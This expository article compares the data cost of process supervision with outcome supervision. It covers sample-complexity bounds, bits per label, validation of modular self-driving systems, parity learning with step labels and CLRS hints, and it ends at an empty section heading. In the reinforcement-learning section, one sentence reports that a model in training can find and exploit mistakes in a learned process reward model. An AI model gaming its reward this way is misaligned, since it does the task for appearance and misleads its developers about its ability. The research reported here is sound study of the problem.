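# The data cost of supervising how a model reaches its answer, compared with supervising the answer alone

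## What is supervised, and how the cost is counted

Machine learning fits a program to examples. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example pairs an input with the desired output, and training adjusts the program's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs match those in the examples. A neural network that sorts knee X-rays into healthy and arthritic may be trained only on images and their diagnoses. The network computes thousands of other numbers between the image and the diagnosis, and ordinary training does not specify what those numbers should be.

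Developers can also require the network to pass through particular intermediate results, and supply the correct values during training. The usual hope is that a network trained on these values as well as the answer will need fewer examples. But a person or a machine has to produce the extra labels. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which part of the computation is supervised and what is counted as a cost.

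### Four ways to supervise one sum

The schoolbook method for adding 128 and 367 starts on the right. First, 8 + 7 = 15, which gives a 5 and a carry of 1; then 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, with a carry of 0; then 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so the sum is 495. The carries are intermediate variables, quantities computed between input and output. A system's internal route is the sequence of intermediate variables it uses to get from input to output. A network could reach the same sum by another route, such as estimating the hundreds first and correcting them later, or it could have memorised the answer.

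**Outcome supervision** is a training signal that depends only on the final output or its correctness. In the stronger form, the training data shows the right answer, 495. In the weaker form, a grader only marks the network's own attempt right or wrong.

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a fragment of a word or, in small models, a single character. When adding two numbers, for example, the model can write out the carries before the sum. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and process supervision is a training signal on its steps. Developers may supply correct steps for the model to imitate, or collect step labels, which are judgments that one step of a solution is right or wrong.

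**Named concepts.** A concept label is a human-readable attribute of the input, given during training alongside the output label. For 128 + 367, the labels could be "units column carries: yes" and "tens column carries: no". The network has to predict both and use them to compute the sum. For a knee X-ray, the concept might be a bone spur, which a radiologist has to look for.

**Hidden activations** are the numbers inside the network while it runs. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, can test whether the carry is present at some layer, and training can penalise the network whenever the probe fails. But a carry that a probe can read may still not affect the answer. Interchange interventions test whether it does by replacing part of the hidden state on one input with the corresponding part from another input. For example, suppose one group of activations is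 meant to hold the carry out of the units column. The intervention copies the group's values from a run on 121 + 361, where that carry is 0, into a run on 128 + 367, where it is 1. If the group does hold the carry, the output should change from 495 to 485, and training can penalise the network for any other output.

Much of the work on written steps uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts and makes the better-rewarded behaviour more probable. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the model. For rewards on outcomes, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes the objective as the average E[r(x, y)], where x is a prompt, y the model's response and r the reward for the finished response. The reward may come from an exact check, such as an answer key, or from a reward model, a second network that learns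 to predict the grade. An outcome reward model scores whole solutions and learns from whether the final answer was correct, while a process reward model scores each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that because process reward models are learned from imperfect labels, a model in training can find and exploit their mistakes.

### How many examples are enough

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. The error, ε, is the fraction of new inputs that the learner gets wrong. The confidence is 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the training sample is so unrepresentative that learning fails.

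The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many different rules it has to choose among. For rules with yes/no outputs, the standard measure of this is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "everything above this cut-off is a yes" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label two numbers in every possible way, because no cut-off makes the smaller one a yes and the larger one a no.

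If some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, then about

(d + log 1/δ) / ε

examples suffice, up to a constant factor, and no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant. Lower bounds of this form date from 1989. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, found a method that matches them for every class of finite VC dimension. With d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1,300. Demanding an error of 0.1% multiplies that by ten. Cutting the risk of failure a hundredfold only raises it to about 1,760. The constant matters too: the explicit lower bound for the original figures is about 300.

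*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) explains where the 1/ε comes from. Two candidate rules that disagree on 1% of inputs look identical until one of those inputs turns up, which takes about a hundred examples. When labels are noisy or no rule fits perfectly, the number of examples needed rises to the order of 1/ε², a result that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) reviews, and the 1,300 examples become 130,000.

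These worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic for large neural networks to forecast how much data a project will need, but they are more useful for showing where a saving could come from. Adding two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million possible inputs, so a learner that assumes nothing about how the inputs relate has a VC dimension of a million for any yes/no question about the sum. The rule for one column takes two digits and an incoming carry, so it has only 200 cases. If the carries are labelled, the learner can learn this rule instead, which reduces the VC dimension by a factor of 5,000.

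### Four units of cost

Data cost can be counted in examples, individual labels, human hours (or the money paid for them), or computation. These counts can differ even for a single data set. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels from people, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Experiments on addition show that a training format can need less data when measured in one unit but more when measured in another. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a language model of 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of up to three digits, in four formats. The first gave the answer's digits in the usual order, and the second reversed them, so the answer to 128 + 367 was written as 594. The third wrote the digit and carry for each column before the answer, and the fourth, the most detailed,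 spelled out every operation. Each total in the last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Training format | Examples for perfect accuracy | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | over 130,000 |
| Reversed digits | 2,500, or over 4,000 | 15 | 38,000, or over 60,000 |
| Digits and carries | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
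| Every operation | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

(The paper gives both figures for reversed digits in different places, but the ranking is the same with either.) The most detailed format needs the fewest examples, but it takes more than four times as many training tokens as reversed digits, and tokens roughly track computation. It also takes more tokens after training, because the model has to write out its steps every time someone uses it. An answer takes 258 tokens, compared with 6 for reversed digits. All four formats require little human time because a short program can generate them.

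Outside arithmetic, human labor is often the largest cost. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that labels from people are reliable but expensive. Estimating a step's quality from the outcomes of rollouts replaces some of that annotation with computation, but the estimate is indirect and may be less accurate.

### Information in the data, and the work of extracting it

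A data set can contain enough information to determine an answer even when no practical algorithm can find it. For example, a page of text and its enciphered version usually determine a 128-bit key, because almost every wrong key would fail to reproduce the page, but no computer could try all 2^128 keys. Statistical cost concerns whether the data contain the information, while computational cost concerns whether a practical algorithm can extract it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) builds on this distinction between information that a learner receives and information that it can use.

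Sample complexity is the number of examples needed for learning, regardless of computing time. Hanneke's method takes a majority vote among many classifiers, each of which fits its own part of the data perfectly. The proof assumes that some procedure will find these classifiers, and the bound does not include the time the search takes.

The addition experiment separates the two costs unusually well. Apart from a delimiter at each end, the reversed format contains the same information as the usual one. With the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85% even at 10,000 examples; with the digits of the sum reversed, the same network learned to add perfectly. Lee and colleagues explain that a model writing the leading digit first has to take every digit of both numbers into account, whereas a model writing the last digit first needs only one column, then one more column and a carry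 for each later digit. So the missing accuracy, nearly 15 points, came from the difficulty of the computation, and recovering it did not require more information per example. Written carries probably help partly in the same way, since they add no information for anyone who knows column addition. Such a reader can work them out from the numbers and the sum: in 128 + 367 = 495, the tens digit 9 is one more than 2 + 6, so a one was carried.

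The distinction matters whenever process supervision beats outcome supervision in an experiment, because the gap may reflect poor use of the outcome data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, suspect that this happens in reinforcement learning, based on a proof that holds when the training data cover the relevant situations well enough.

### Bits per label

Suppose a model writes a 20-step solution to a mathematics problem. A label that marks the answer right or wrong has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A label that identifies the first wrong step, or indicates that there is none, has 21 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

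Both numbers are ceilings. If a fraction p of attempts are right, a verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 50%, but only 0.08 at 99%, when the verdict is nearly always the expected one. The essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to contrast grading an attempt with showing the answer. A model that has one chance in a thousand of producing the right answer gains about 10 bits from seeing it, and about a hundredth of a bit from a verdict on its own attempt.

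The first-error label also carries less than its maximum information, because the 21 values are not equally likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that at a constant error rate per step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so early positions are more likely than late ones. With a 5% chance of error at each step, 36% of solutions contain no mistake, and the verdict carries 0.94 bits while the first-error label carries 3.7. With a 1% chance, the verdict carries 0.68 bits and the first-error label 1.5. The first-error label's advantage shrinks from about fourfold to about twofold as the model improves, because more solutions are correct and have no error to locate.

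The work needed to label a solution depends on whether an answer key exists. Lightman and colleagues observe that without a key, people already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking its location takes hardly any extra work. If there is a key, a machine can judge correctness with almost no human work, but someone still has to read the solution to locate the mistake.

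Labels with 4.4 times the bits don't necessarily reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.4, because the bits have to distinguish the right rule from its rivals. Suppose a faulty adder drops the carry out of the tens column only when both tens digits are 9, which happens in one sum in a hundred. Its carries and its answers go wrong on the same inputs, so carry labels expose the fault no sooner than the sums do. Carry labels would immediately expose a rival that gets most sums right without using carries. In the extreme case where the steps are independent of the output, Altabaa and colleagues show that supervising the steps brings no statistical advantage. When Lee and colleagues made the steps wrong by replacing their digits and carries with random ones, the network needed more examples to reach full accuracy, although it did eventually reach it.

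Such upper bounds on a label's information become looser as the label gets larger. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a written comment of 1,024 tokens could in principle carry 17,600. The second bound is about five thousand times the first, but nobody expects one comment to replace that many scores.

A model can also learn a lot from few bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, and so at most 5.3 million bits of verdicts. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts learning from ordinary text at about 3 bits per token, so fewer than two million tokens would supply as much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, proposes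 that so few bits can suffice because a verdict bears directly on success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. The essay adds that this works only for a model that already succeeds some of the time. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) leaves open the question of when such verdicts are statistically sufficient and when a learner must have richer labels.

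## Splitting a self-driving system into supervised modules

The examples so far had error rates (ε) around 1%. A self-driving car has to fail far less often, and because the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε, it also needs far more data. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that developers can avoid needing most of this extra data by splitting the task into modules and supervising each one.

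Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two ways to build a car that keeps its lane and adapts its speed on a highway. In the end-to-end design, one network receives the camera video and radar signal and outputs steering and acceleration. It learns from recordings of those inputs and outputs, which is outcome supervision. In the modular design, one module finds vehicles in the camera image, a second finds them in the radar signal, and a third combines the two. Other modules find the lanes and choose manoeuvres. The detected vehicles and lanes are intermediate variables, and somebody has to label them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that end-to-end training has the advantage of not needing these labels.

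Both men worked at Mobileye, a company that sells modular driving systems. That doesn't affect the proofs, but the assumptions deserve a close look.

### Checking a system that almost never fails

Suppose a tester must determine whether a finished end-to-end network fails with probability at most ε or at least 2ε. Even at 2ε, the first failure takes 1/(2ε) examples on average to appear. With far fewer examples, the tester will probably see no failures in either case, and so can't tell the two apart. Validation therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, however the network learned. Unlike the VC bound, this argument doesn't depend on a worst-case distribution of inputs.

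Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take the human rate to be one fatal accident per million hours of driving and ask machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even a billion hours is a lenient test, because a car that fails each trial with probability p has about a 37% chance of getting through 1/p trials without a failure. For 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

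Any change to the planning software restarts the count, because it may introduce a new kind of failure and other drivers will react to the changed car in ways that old recordings don't show. Detection modules are easier to retest because engineers can run a new version on the old recordings.

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. That is less than 1% of 30 billion miles, but it was enough to show 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Counting crashes can therefore establish that a car is much safer than human drivers, but not yet that its fatality rate is a thousand times lower.

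### Multiplying small probabilities

Now suppose that the car hits a vehicle ahead only if its camera, radar and lidar modules all miss it. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) Call these misses z₁, z₂ and z₃, and call the resulting failure g. If the misses were independent, the probability of g would be the product of the three. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a weaker condition. A component's failure z_t is c-approximately independent of the earlier ones if

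P[z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}] ≤ c × P[z_t].

In words, learning that the other components have failed raises this one's failure probability by at most a factor of c. When a failure needs T such components to fail together,

P[g] ≤ c^T × P[z₁] × … × P[z_T].

If three components each fail about once in a million examples and c = 1.1, the bound is 1.331 × 10⁻¹⁸ (the paper gives 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁸).

The components can be things other than sensors. In the paper's first example, an accident happens only if the detector misses a vehicle that is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general, since a car immediately ahead is easy to see and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road. The probability of an accident is then at most the probability of a miss times the probability that a vehicle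 is in a dangerous position.

In practice testers have to estimate the component rates. If a component doesn't fail in m examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its failure rate is at most 4 log(1/δ)/m. Requiring this for all T components at once replaces δ by δ/T. When no component fails, the paper's Corollary 1 becomes

P[g] ≤ (c × 4 log(T/δ) / m)^T.

For m = 10⁷, T = 3 and δ = 0.05, each component's rate is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and with c = 1.1 the bound on the joint failure is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the whole system on the same ten million examples would give a bound of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and reaching 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ that way would take two hundred billion times as many examples. Testing the components takes much less extra work, since testers judge three components on every example and so make 30 million judgments instead of 10 million.

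### What fog does to the bound

All of this depends on c, which tests of the separate components don't measure. Suppose that one in ten million examples has fog dense enough to blind all three sensors. Each component can still have an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁶, but the system fails at least once in ten million examples, which is tens of billions of times more often than the bound allows.

The argument fails when fog can make all three sensors fail together. One camera failure in ten is now due to fog, so a camera failure raises the radar's failure probability from one in a million to about one in ten, which makes c about 100,000. If the camera and the radar have both failed, fog is almost certainly the reason, and the lidar will almost certainly fail too.

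A milder common cause does less damage. Suppose that fog covers 1% of driving and that all failures happen in it, but that each sensor fails there independently, once in ten thousand examples. Then c is 100. In every row of this table, each component fails once in a million examples overall:

| Relation between the failures | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Approximately independent, c = 1.1 | at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
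| Only in fog, but independent there | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Rare fog blinds all three at once | 10⁻⁷ |

The figure in the third row is ten thousand times worse than the one in the first, but it is still tiny. So the method tolerates conditions that make every sensor somewhat less reliable, but not a condition that disables them all.

Component tests can easily miss the bad case. If blinding fog were the only cause of failure and appeared once in ten million examples, a test on ten million examples would have a 37% chance of containing no such fog. A tester who assumed c = 1.1 would then certify a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, when the true rate is one in ten million.

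Measuring c directly would take about as many examples as testing the whole system. To check that the radar fails at most 1.1 times in a million when the camera has already failed, a tester needs on the order of a million camera failures, and therefore 10¹² examples. Checking the lidar when both other sensors have failed takes about 10¹⁸. The saving therefore has to come from prior knowledge of how the sensors work.

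Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer some of that knowledge in the 2017 paper. Radar works in bad weather, and cameras aren't affected by the metal objects that cause radar errors. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they argue that the camera will tend to miss real objects, while the lidar will report objects that aren't there, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. They therefore require approximate independence only between errors of the same kind. They also expect a car with a degraded sensor to slow down, which makes an emergency stop less dangerous.

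Their later design takes a majority vote among three subsystems, because braking whenever any one of them reported danger would mean braking for every ghost. Two wrong votes are enough to cause an error, so the bound is 6cp², where p is the largest rate of misses or ghosts in any subsystem. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1.1, the bound is just under 10⁻⁹, and the test takes on the order of 100,000 hours instead of a billion.

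These physical arguments are fairly convincing for a camera paired with a radar, but much less convincing for two neural networks that process the same kind of image. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that networks performing the same vision task can make correlated errors even when they have different architectures and are trained separately on separate data. Mobileye relies on both kinds of redundancy. It pairs a camera subsystem with a radar and lidar subsystem, and runs different vehicle-detection algorithms within the camera subsystem.

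Another way to handle fog is for the system to stop driving in it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which discusses BMW's Personal Pilot L3, assumes that monitors detect extreme weather and trigger either a driver takeover or a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under the framework, redundancy does not lower the level of integrity required of each channel.

The car can fail even when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua bound the system's failure rate by twice the sum of the module failure rates, plus the probability of such a failure. Their example is a tyre that suddenly explodes, and they assume the probability is close to zero. But it also includes failures in any situation for which nobody built a module, perhaps a police officer directing traffic by hand. Testing the modules doesn't bound this probability, and bounding it with data alone takes on the order of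 1/ε examples again.

### How much of this concerns training?

Despite the paper's title, Corollary 1 is a result about validation. It treats each component as a coin with a fixed bias, so the examples have to be ones on which the component didn't train. For training, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the standard VC bound and say that an end-to-end system will probably need several orders of magnitude more examples than its validation does. They don't prove that the modules can learn from fewer. (Proofs of that kind, for learners that see whole chains of reasoning, came later.)

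Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz presented a result about training in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, their slides for Mobileye's 2024 Driving AI event. They imagine three sensors that each indicate the wrong answer with probability ε, independently of the others. The radar and lidar signals are easy to read, but the camera's answer is the product of three separate bits, so it takes longer to learn.

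If developers train one network per sensor, each with error rate ε, and take a majority vote, the combined error is about 3ε², or three in a million for ε = 1/1000. A single network that receives all the signals quickly learns to use the radar and lidar, but its error then stays at ε because it can only guess when the two disagree. It learns to use the camera mainly from those disagreements, which make up only about 2ε of the data, so this takes about 1/ε times as long as training on the camera alone.

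The combined data contain enough information to train the network, so the obstacle is computational. The benefit comes from separating the networks, which doesn't require intermediate labels because the same final answer can train all three. Here too, the theorem assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

### End-to-end training with labelled intermediate outputs

Driving companies no longer treat the two designs as mutually exclusive. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes an interview in which Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." In such a system, training uses the error in the planned path to adjust every module, including those that detect objects.

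Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of this type. Its components pass learned numerical representations to one another, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these outputs to check planned paths during driving, run simulations and provide feedback in reinforcement learning. Waymo has also moved from many specialised modules to a few large models, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the older arrangement unmaintainable at scale.

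General Motors has chosen a similar design. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a shared network, trained end-to-end, with decoders that produce readable maps and tracks of other road users. Both the planner and the guardrails that check its paths can use these outputs. That makes them easier to inspect, but it also creates a common cause of failure, because both may miss a pedestrian that the decoder misses. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) likewise describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms.

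Tesla and the British company Wayve rely more on a single network. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's earlier modular software was much easier to debug, but human values were hard to write as code. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that the standards Waymo advocates also favour a company with Waymo's head start.

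The companies mostly say which approach needs more data without giving measurements. Agarwal rates the data requirements of modular systems as low and those of end-to-end systems as high, but gives no figures. Elon Musk gave one in January 2026, saying that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's fleet passed that mark in the spring with human drivers supervising, and Carscoops reported that an unsupervised version still didn't appear close. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports Mobileye's Shashua as saying that real recordings are enough to train perception, but that planning needs far more data because the car's actions change what other drivers do. Mobileye gets that data from simulation, up to a billion hours overnight.

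The best measurements come from Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving to predict a car's path directly from camera images, with no intermediate tracking or mapping. They estimate from the fitted curve that reducing the error at the end of the three-second path by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% reduction 29,000, and a 5% reduction 273,000. Part of this data requirement came from the size of the network. A larger one matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours, 63% less data, without any intermediate labels.

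When the networks steered a simulated car along a highway, training them on more than 256 hours of recordings didn't increase the distance between departures from the road, which stayed at about one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the car's own mistakes, which lead it into situations missing from the recordings. They suggest recovery examples, training in simulation or auxiliary tasks as remedies, but they didn't test how much less data the networks would need if they were also trained on labelled intermediate outputs.

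The labels can require little manual work. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that coarse labels of camera images, which take an estimated 50 hours to produce, improved driving in simulated traffic and made training more predictable. With CILRS, an earlier driving network that learns without such labels, the best of several training runs succeeded twice as often as the worst, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. At Mobileye, software produces many of the labels offline. It can use data from an expensive lidar, and it can use later frames of a recording to label a car that is hidden now but comes into view a second later.

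## Learning algorithms from their intermediate states: parity and the CLRS benchmark

Labels for vehicles and lanes cost money, so measuring how much driving data they save is expensive. The savings from intermediate labels are easier to study in tasks with a known algorithm, because a short program can produce every intermediate state. Ordinary training can't learn the parity of a few dozen bits without labels for the intermediate states, but on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms, networks often do better when trained without such labels.

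### Parity from outputs alone

A set of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and parity 0 otherwise. In the parity learning problem, each input is d random bits, and its label is the parity of a fixed subset of them. The learner doesn't know which bits are in the subset. It sees labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones.

If d = 30, there are about a billion subsets. Any wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 40 examples, the probability that any wrong subset is left is below one in a thousand.

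The learner doesn't have to search through them one at a time. Let v_i be 1 if bit i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation,

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d = y (mod 2),

and Gaussian elimination, the textbook way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the unknowns. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, put the cost at about d examples and d³ steps of computation, up to constant factors. The method does need clean labels. When some are wrong, the best known algorithm takes time 2^O(d/log d), which *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) cites as a reason to believe that noisy parities are hard to learn from outputs.

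Networks learn by gradient descent instead. The gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the average error, and training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that for parity this direction is nearly the same whichever bits count. Across all subsets, the variance of the gradient is at most

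G² / 2^d,

where G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters.

This is because the hidden subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the labels and the network's responses. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated and can be treated as perpendicular axes. If the network's responses form a vector of length G, the squares of its components along these axes add up to at most G². Over 2^d parities, the average squared component is therefore at most G²/2^d.

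With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than G/33,000. An average over n random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√n, so it takes about a billion examples to detect that part, while Gaussian elimination needs 40 to identify the subset.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a network wide enough to represent every parity, but at around 30 bits its accuracy never rose above chance. A larger network wouldn't have helped, because the theorem holds for any architecture.

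This result has two limits. The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits count, and a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity when all of them do. The theorem also concerns gradients averaged over the data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that training on very small batches can learn parities in polynomial time, but only from a specially constructed starting point, whereas ordinary training starts from random parameters.

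### Labels for the running parity

Now suppose that each example also comes with the running parity, which is the parity of the hidden bits read so far. Take the 8-bit input 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1, and let the hidden bits be numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8:

| Hidden bit | Its value | Running parity before | Running parity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

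The last entry is the answer. A learner that sees only this answer has to find all four positions at once, because any three of the hidden bits are statistically independent of it. A learner that sees the whole last column can find the positions one by one, since each entry depends only on the entry before it and one new bit.

The difference grows quickly with size. For 16 hidden bits among 32, there are about 601 million possible subsets. With the running parity, the bits can be identified one at a time from at most 32 positions each, which leaves at most 512 candidates to check in total.

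Intermediate labels helped in the same way when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced the bits with pictures. Each input was a set of small images, each showing a sloping line, and the answer was whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. A network trained only on this answer learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When training also used the slope of each line as a label, 2,500 steps were enough.

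Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that such labels can make parity learnable. They arranged the steps as a tree. In the example above, bits 2 and 3 have parity 0, bits 5 and 8 have parity 1, and combining these gives the answer, 1. With labels for every node of the tree, the number of examples and training steps a simple recurrent network needs grows only polynomially with d. Without the labels, full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps.

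They also tested a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, at the size of the language model BERT-base. It easily learned 32-bit parity with the labels, but had learned nothing without them after more than two million training steps.

Wies and colleagues extended the proof to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the training data label every gate of a circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from outputs alone. Step labels therefore do more for these functions than make up for a weakness of gradient descent, as they do for parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn from outputs. But the proof needs a very large number of labels. Even for parity it uses on the order of d labels per example, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number would be enough.

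### What the labels cost, and when they fail

Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a one-layer Transformer. With step labels, it can learn any parity in a single gradient update from slightly more than d² examples. They built the two-bit parity operation into the network, so it only has to learn which positions to combine.

Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 100,000 examples, with 64-bit inputs and up to 32 hidden bits. At 31 labels per example, that makes 3.1 million labels. Gaussian elimination would need about 74 outputs for the same one-in-a-thousand risk of failure as before. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Kim and Suzuki weren't looking for the smallest sufficient data set, but the d² in their theorem is also far above d. Step labels make the task feasible for gradient descent, but it still needs much more data than Gaussian elimination.

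The labels also weren't sufficient by themselves. Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training on the 32-bit parity:

| Training signal | Earlier steps seen during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The network's own | No learning |
| All steps | The network's own | Some steps learned, answer at chance |
| All steps | The correct ones | Solved |
| All steps | The network's own, with a check that blocks uninformative ones | Solved |

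Teacher forcing means supplying the correct earlier steps during training. Without it, a network that is still bad at the first level of the tree passes meaningless values to the second, so it learns nothing from the second level's labels. The check holds back each level until the network has learned the one below it.

After training, the network has to rely on its own intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues show that its error on the final answer is at most the sum of its errors on the individual steps. If the error on each step is 0.1%, the final error is at most 3.1% after 31 steps. After 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

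In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine what makes a set of steps useful. They measure a task by its globality degree, roughly the smallest number of input tokens that together give substantial information about the answer. The parity of k hidden bits among at least 2k has degree k, but writing out the running parity lowers the degree to 2 at every step. They conjecture that Transformers learn efficiently only when the degree stays constant as inputs grow, and they prove one direction of this for a task about cycles in graphs. The proof also covers a model that can write intermediate text but gets no labels for it, so extra writing space alone doesn't make that task efficient to learn.

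A model trained on correct steps can still overfit to its training examples. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model to trace paths of 6 steps through a graph, it did so perfectly but failed on paths of 12. To address this, they hid everything except the question and the latest state, so that the model had to learn a rule for one step. Models trained this way on parities of up to 30 bits worked on inputs of up to 50 or 55 bits.

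*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a Transformer can learn parity while training gradually removes the written steps, in log₂ k stages for k hidden bits. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer model, which ends up giving the answer in a single step. The developer still pays for the labels, but users no longer pay for the tokens in the written steps. The steps also don't have to come in a standard order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives an algorithm that learns noisy parities from several sources, each of which goes through the hidden bits in its own order.

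### Hints in CLRS

The CLRS benchmark, named after a standard algorithms textbook, covers sorting, searching, shortest paths and other classical problems. The usual learner is a graph neural network. It keeps a list of numbers for each element of the input, such as an item in an array or a node in a graph, and repeatedly updates each list using information from the others. Training uses inputs of up to 16 elements, and the standard test uses 64.

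The benchmark also supplies hints, which are the algorithm's states at each step. For bubble sort, a hint is the current order of the items and the two items being compared. In the standard method, the network is trained to predict the next hint at every step, and its prediction becomes part of the input to the next step. A program generates the hints, but somebody first has to design them for each algorithm so that the network can get from one to the next in a single update.

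Given the results on parity, one would expect hints to help a lot. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, found that on average they made the final answers worse. They trained three kinds of network on all 30 algorithms:

| Network | Mean score with hints | Mean score without hints | Algorithms on which omitting hints was better |
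|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 51.0 | 60.0 | 22 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3 | 57.0 | 20 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.7 | 49.5 | 16 of 30 |

These scores are for the larger test inputs. On new inputs of the size used in training, Mahdavi and colleagues usually saw almost perfect accuracy, so gradient descent could learn well from the outputs alone. This is probably because the outputs contain much more information than a parity bit. In a sorting example, for instance, each item's label is the item that should come before it, and a network can get some of these labels right before it gets them all right. Hints therefore can't do much to reduce the number of examples needed at the training size, but they could still steer the network towards a rule that also works on larger inputs.

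### Removing the hints, or using them differently

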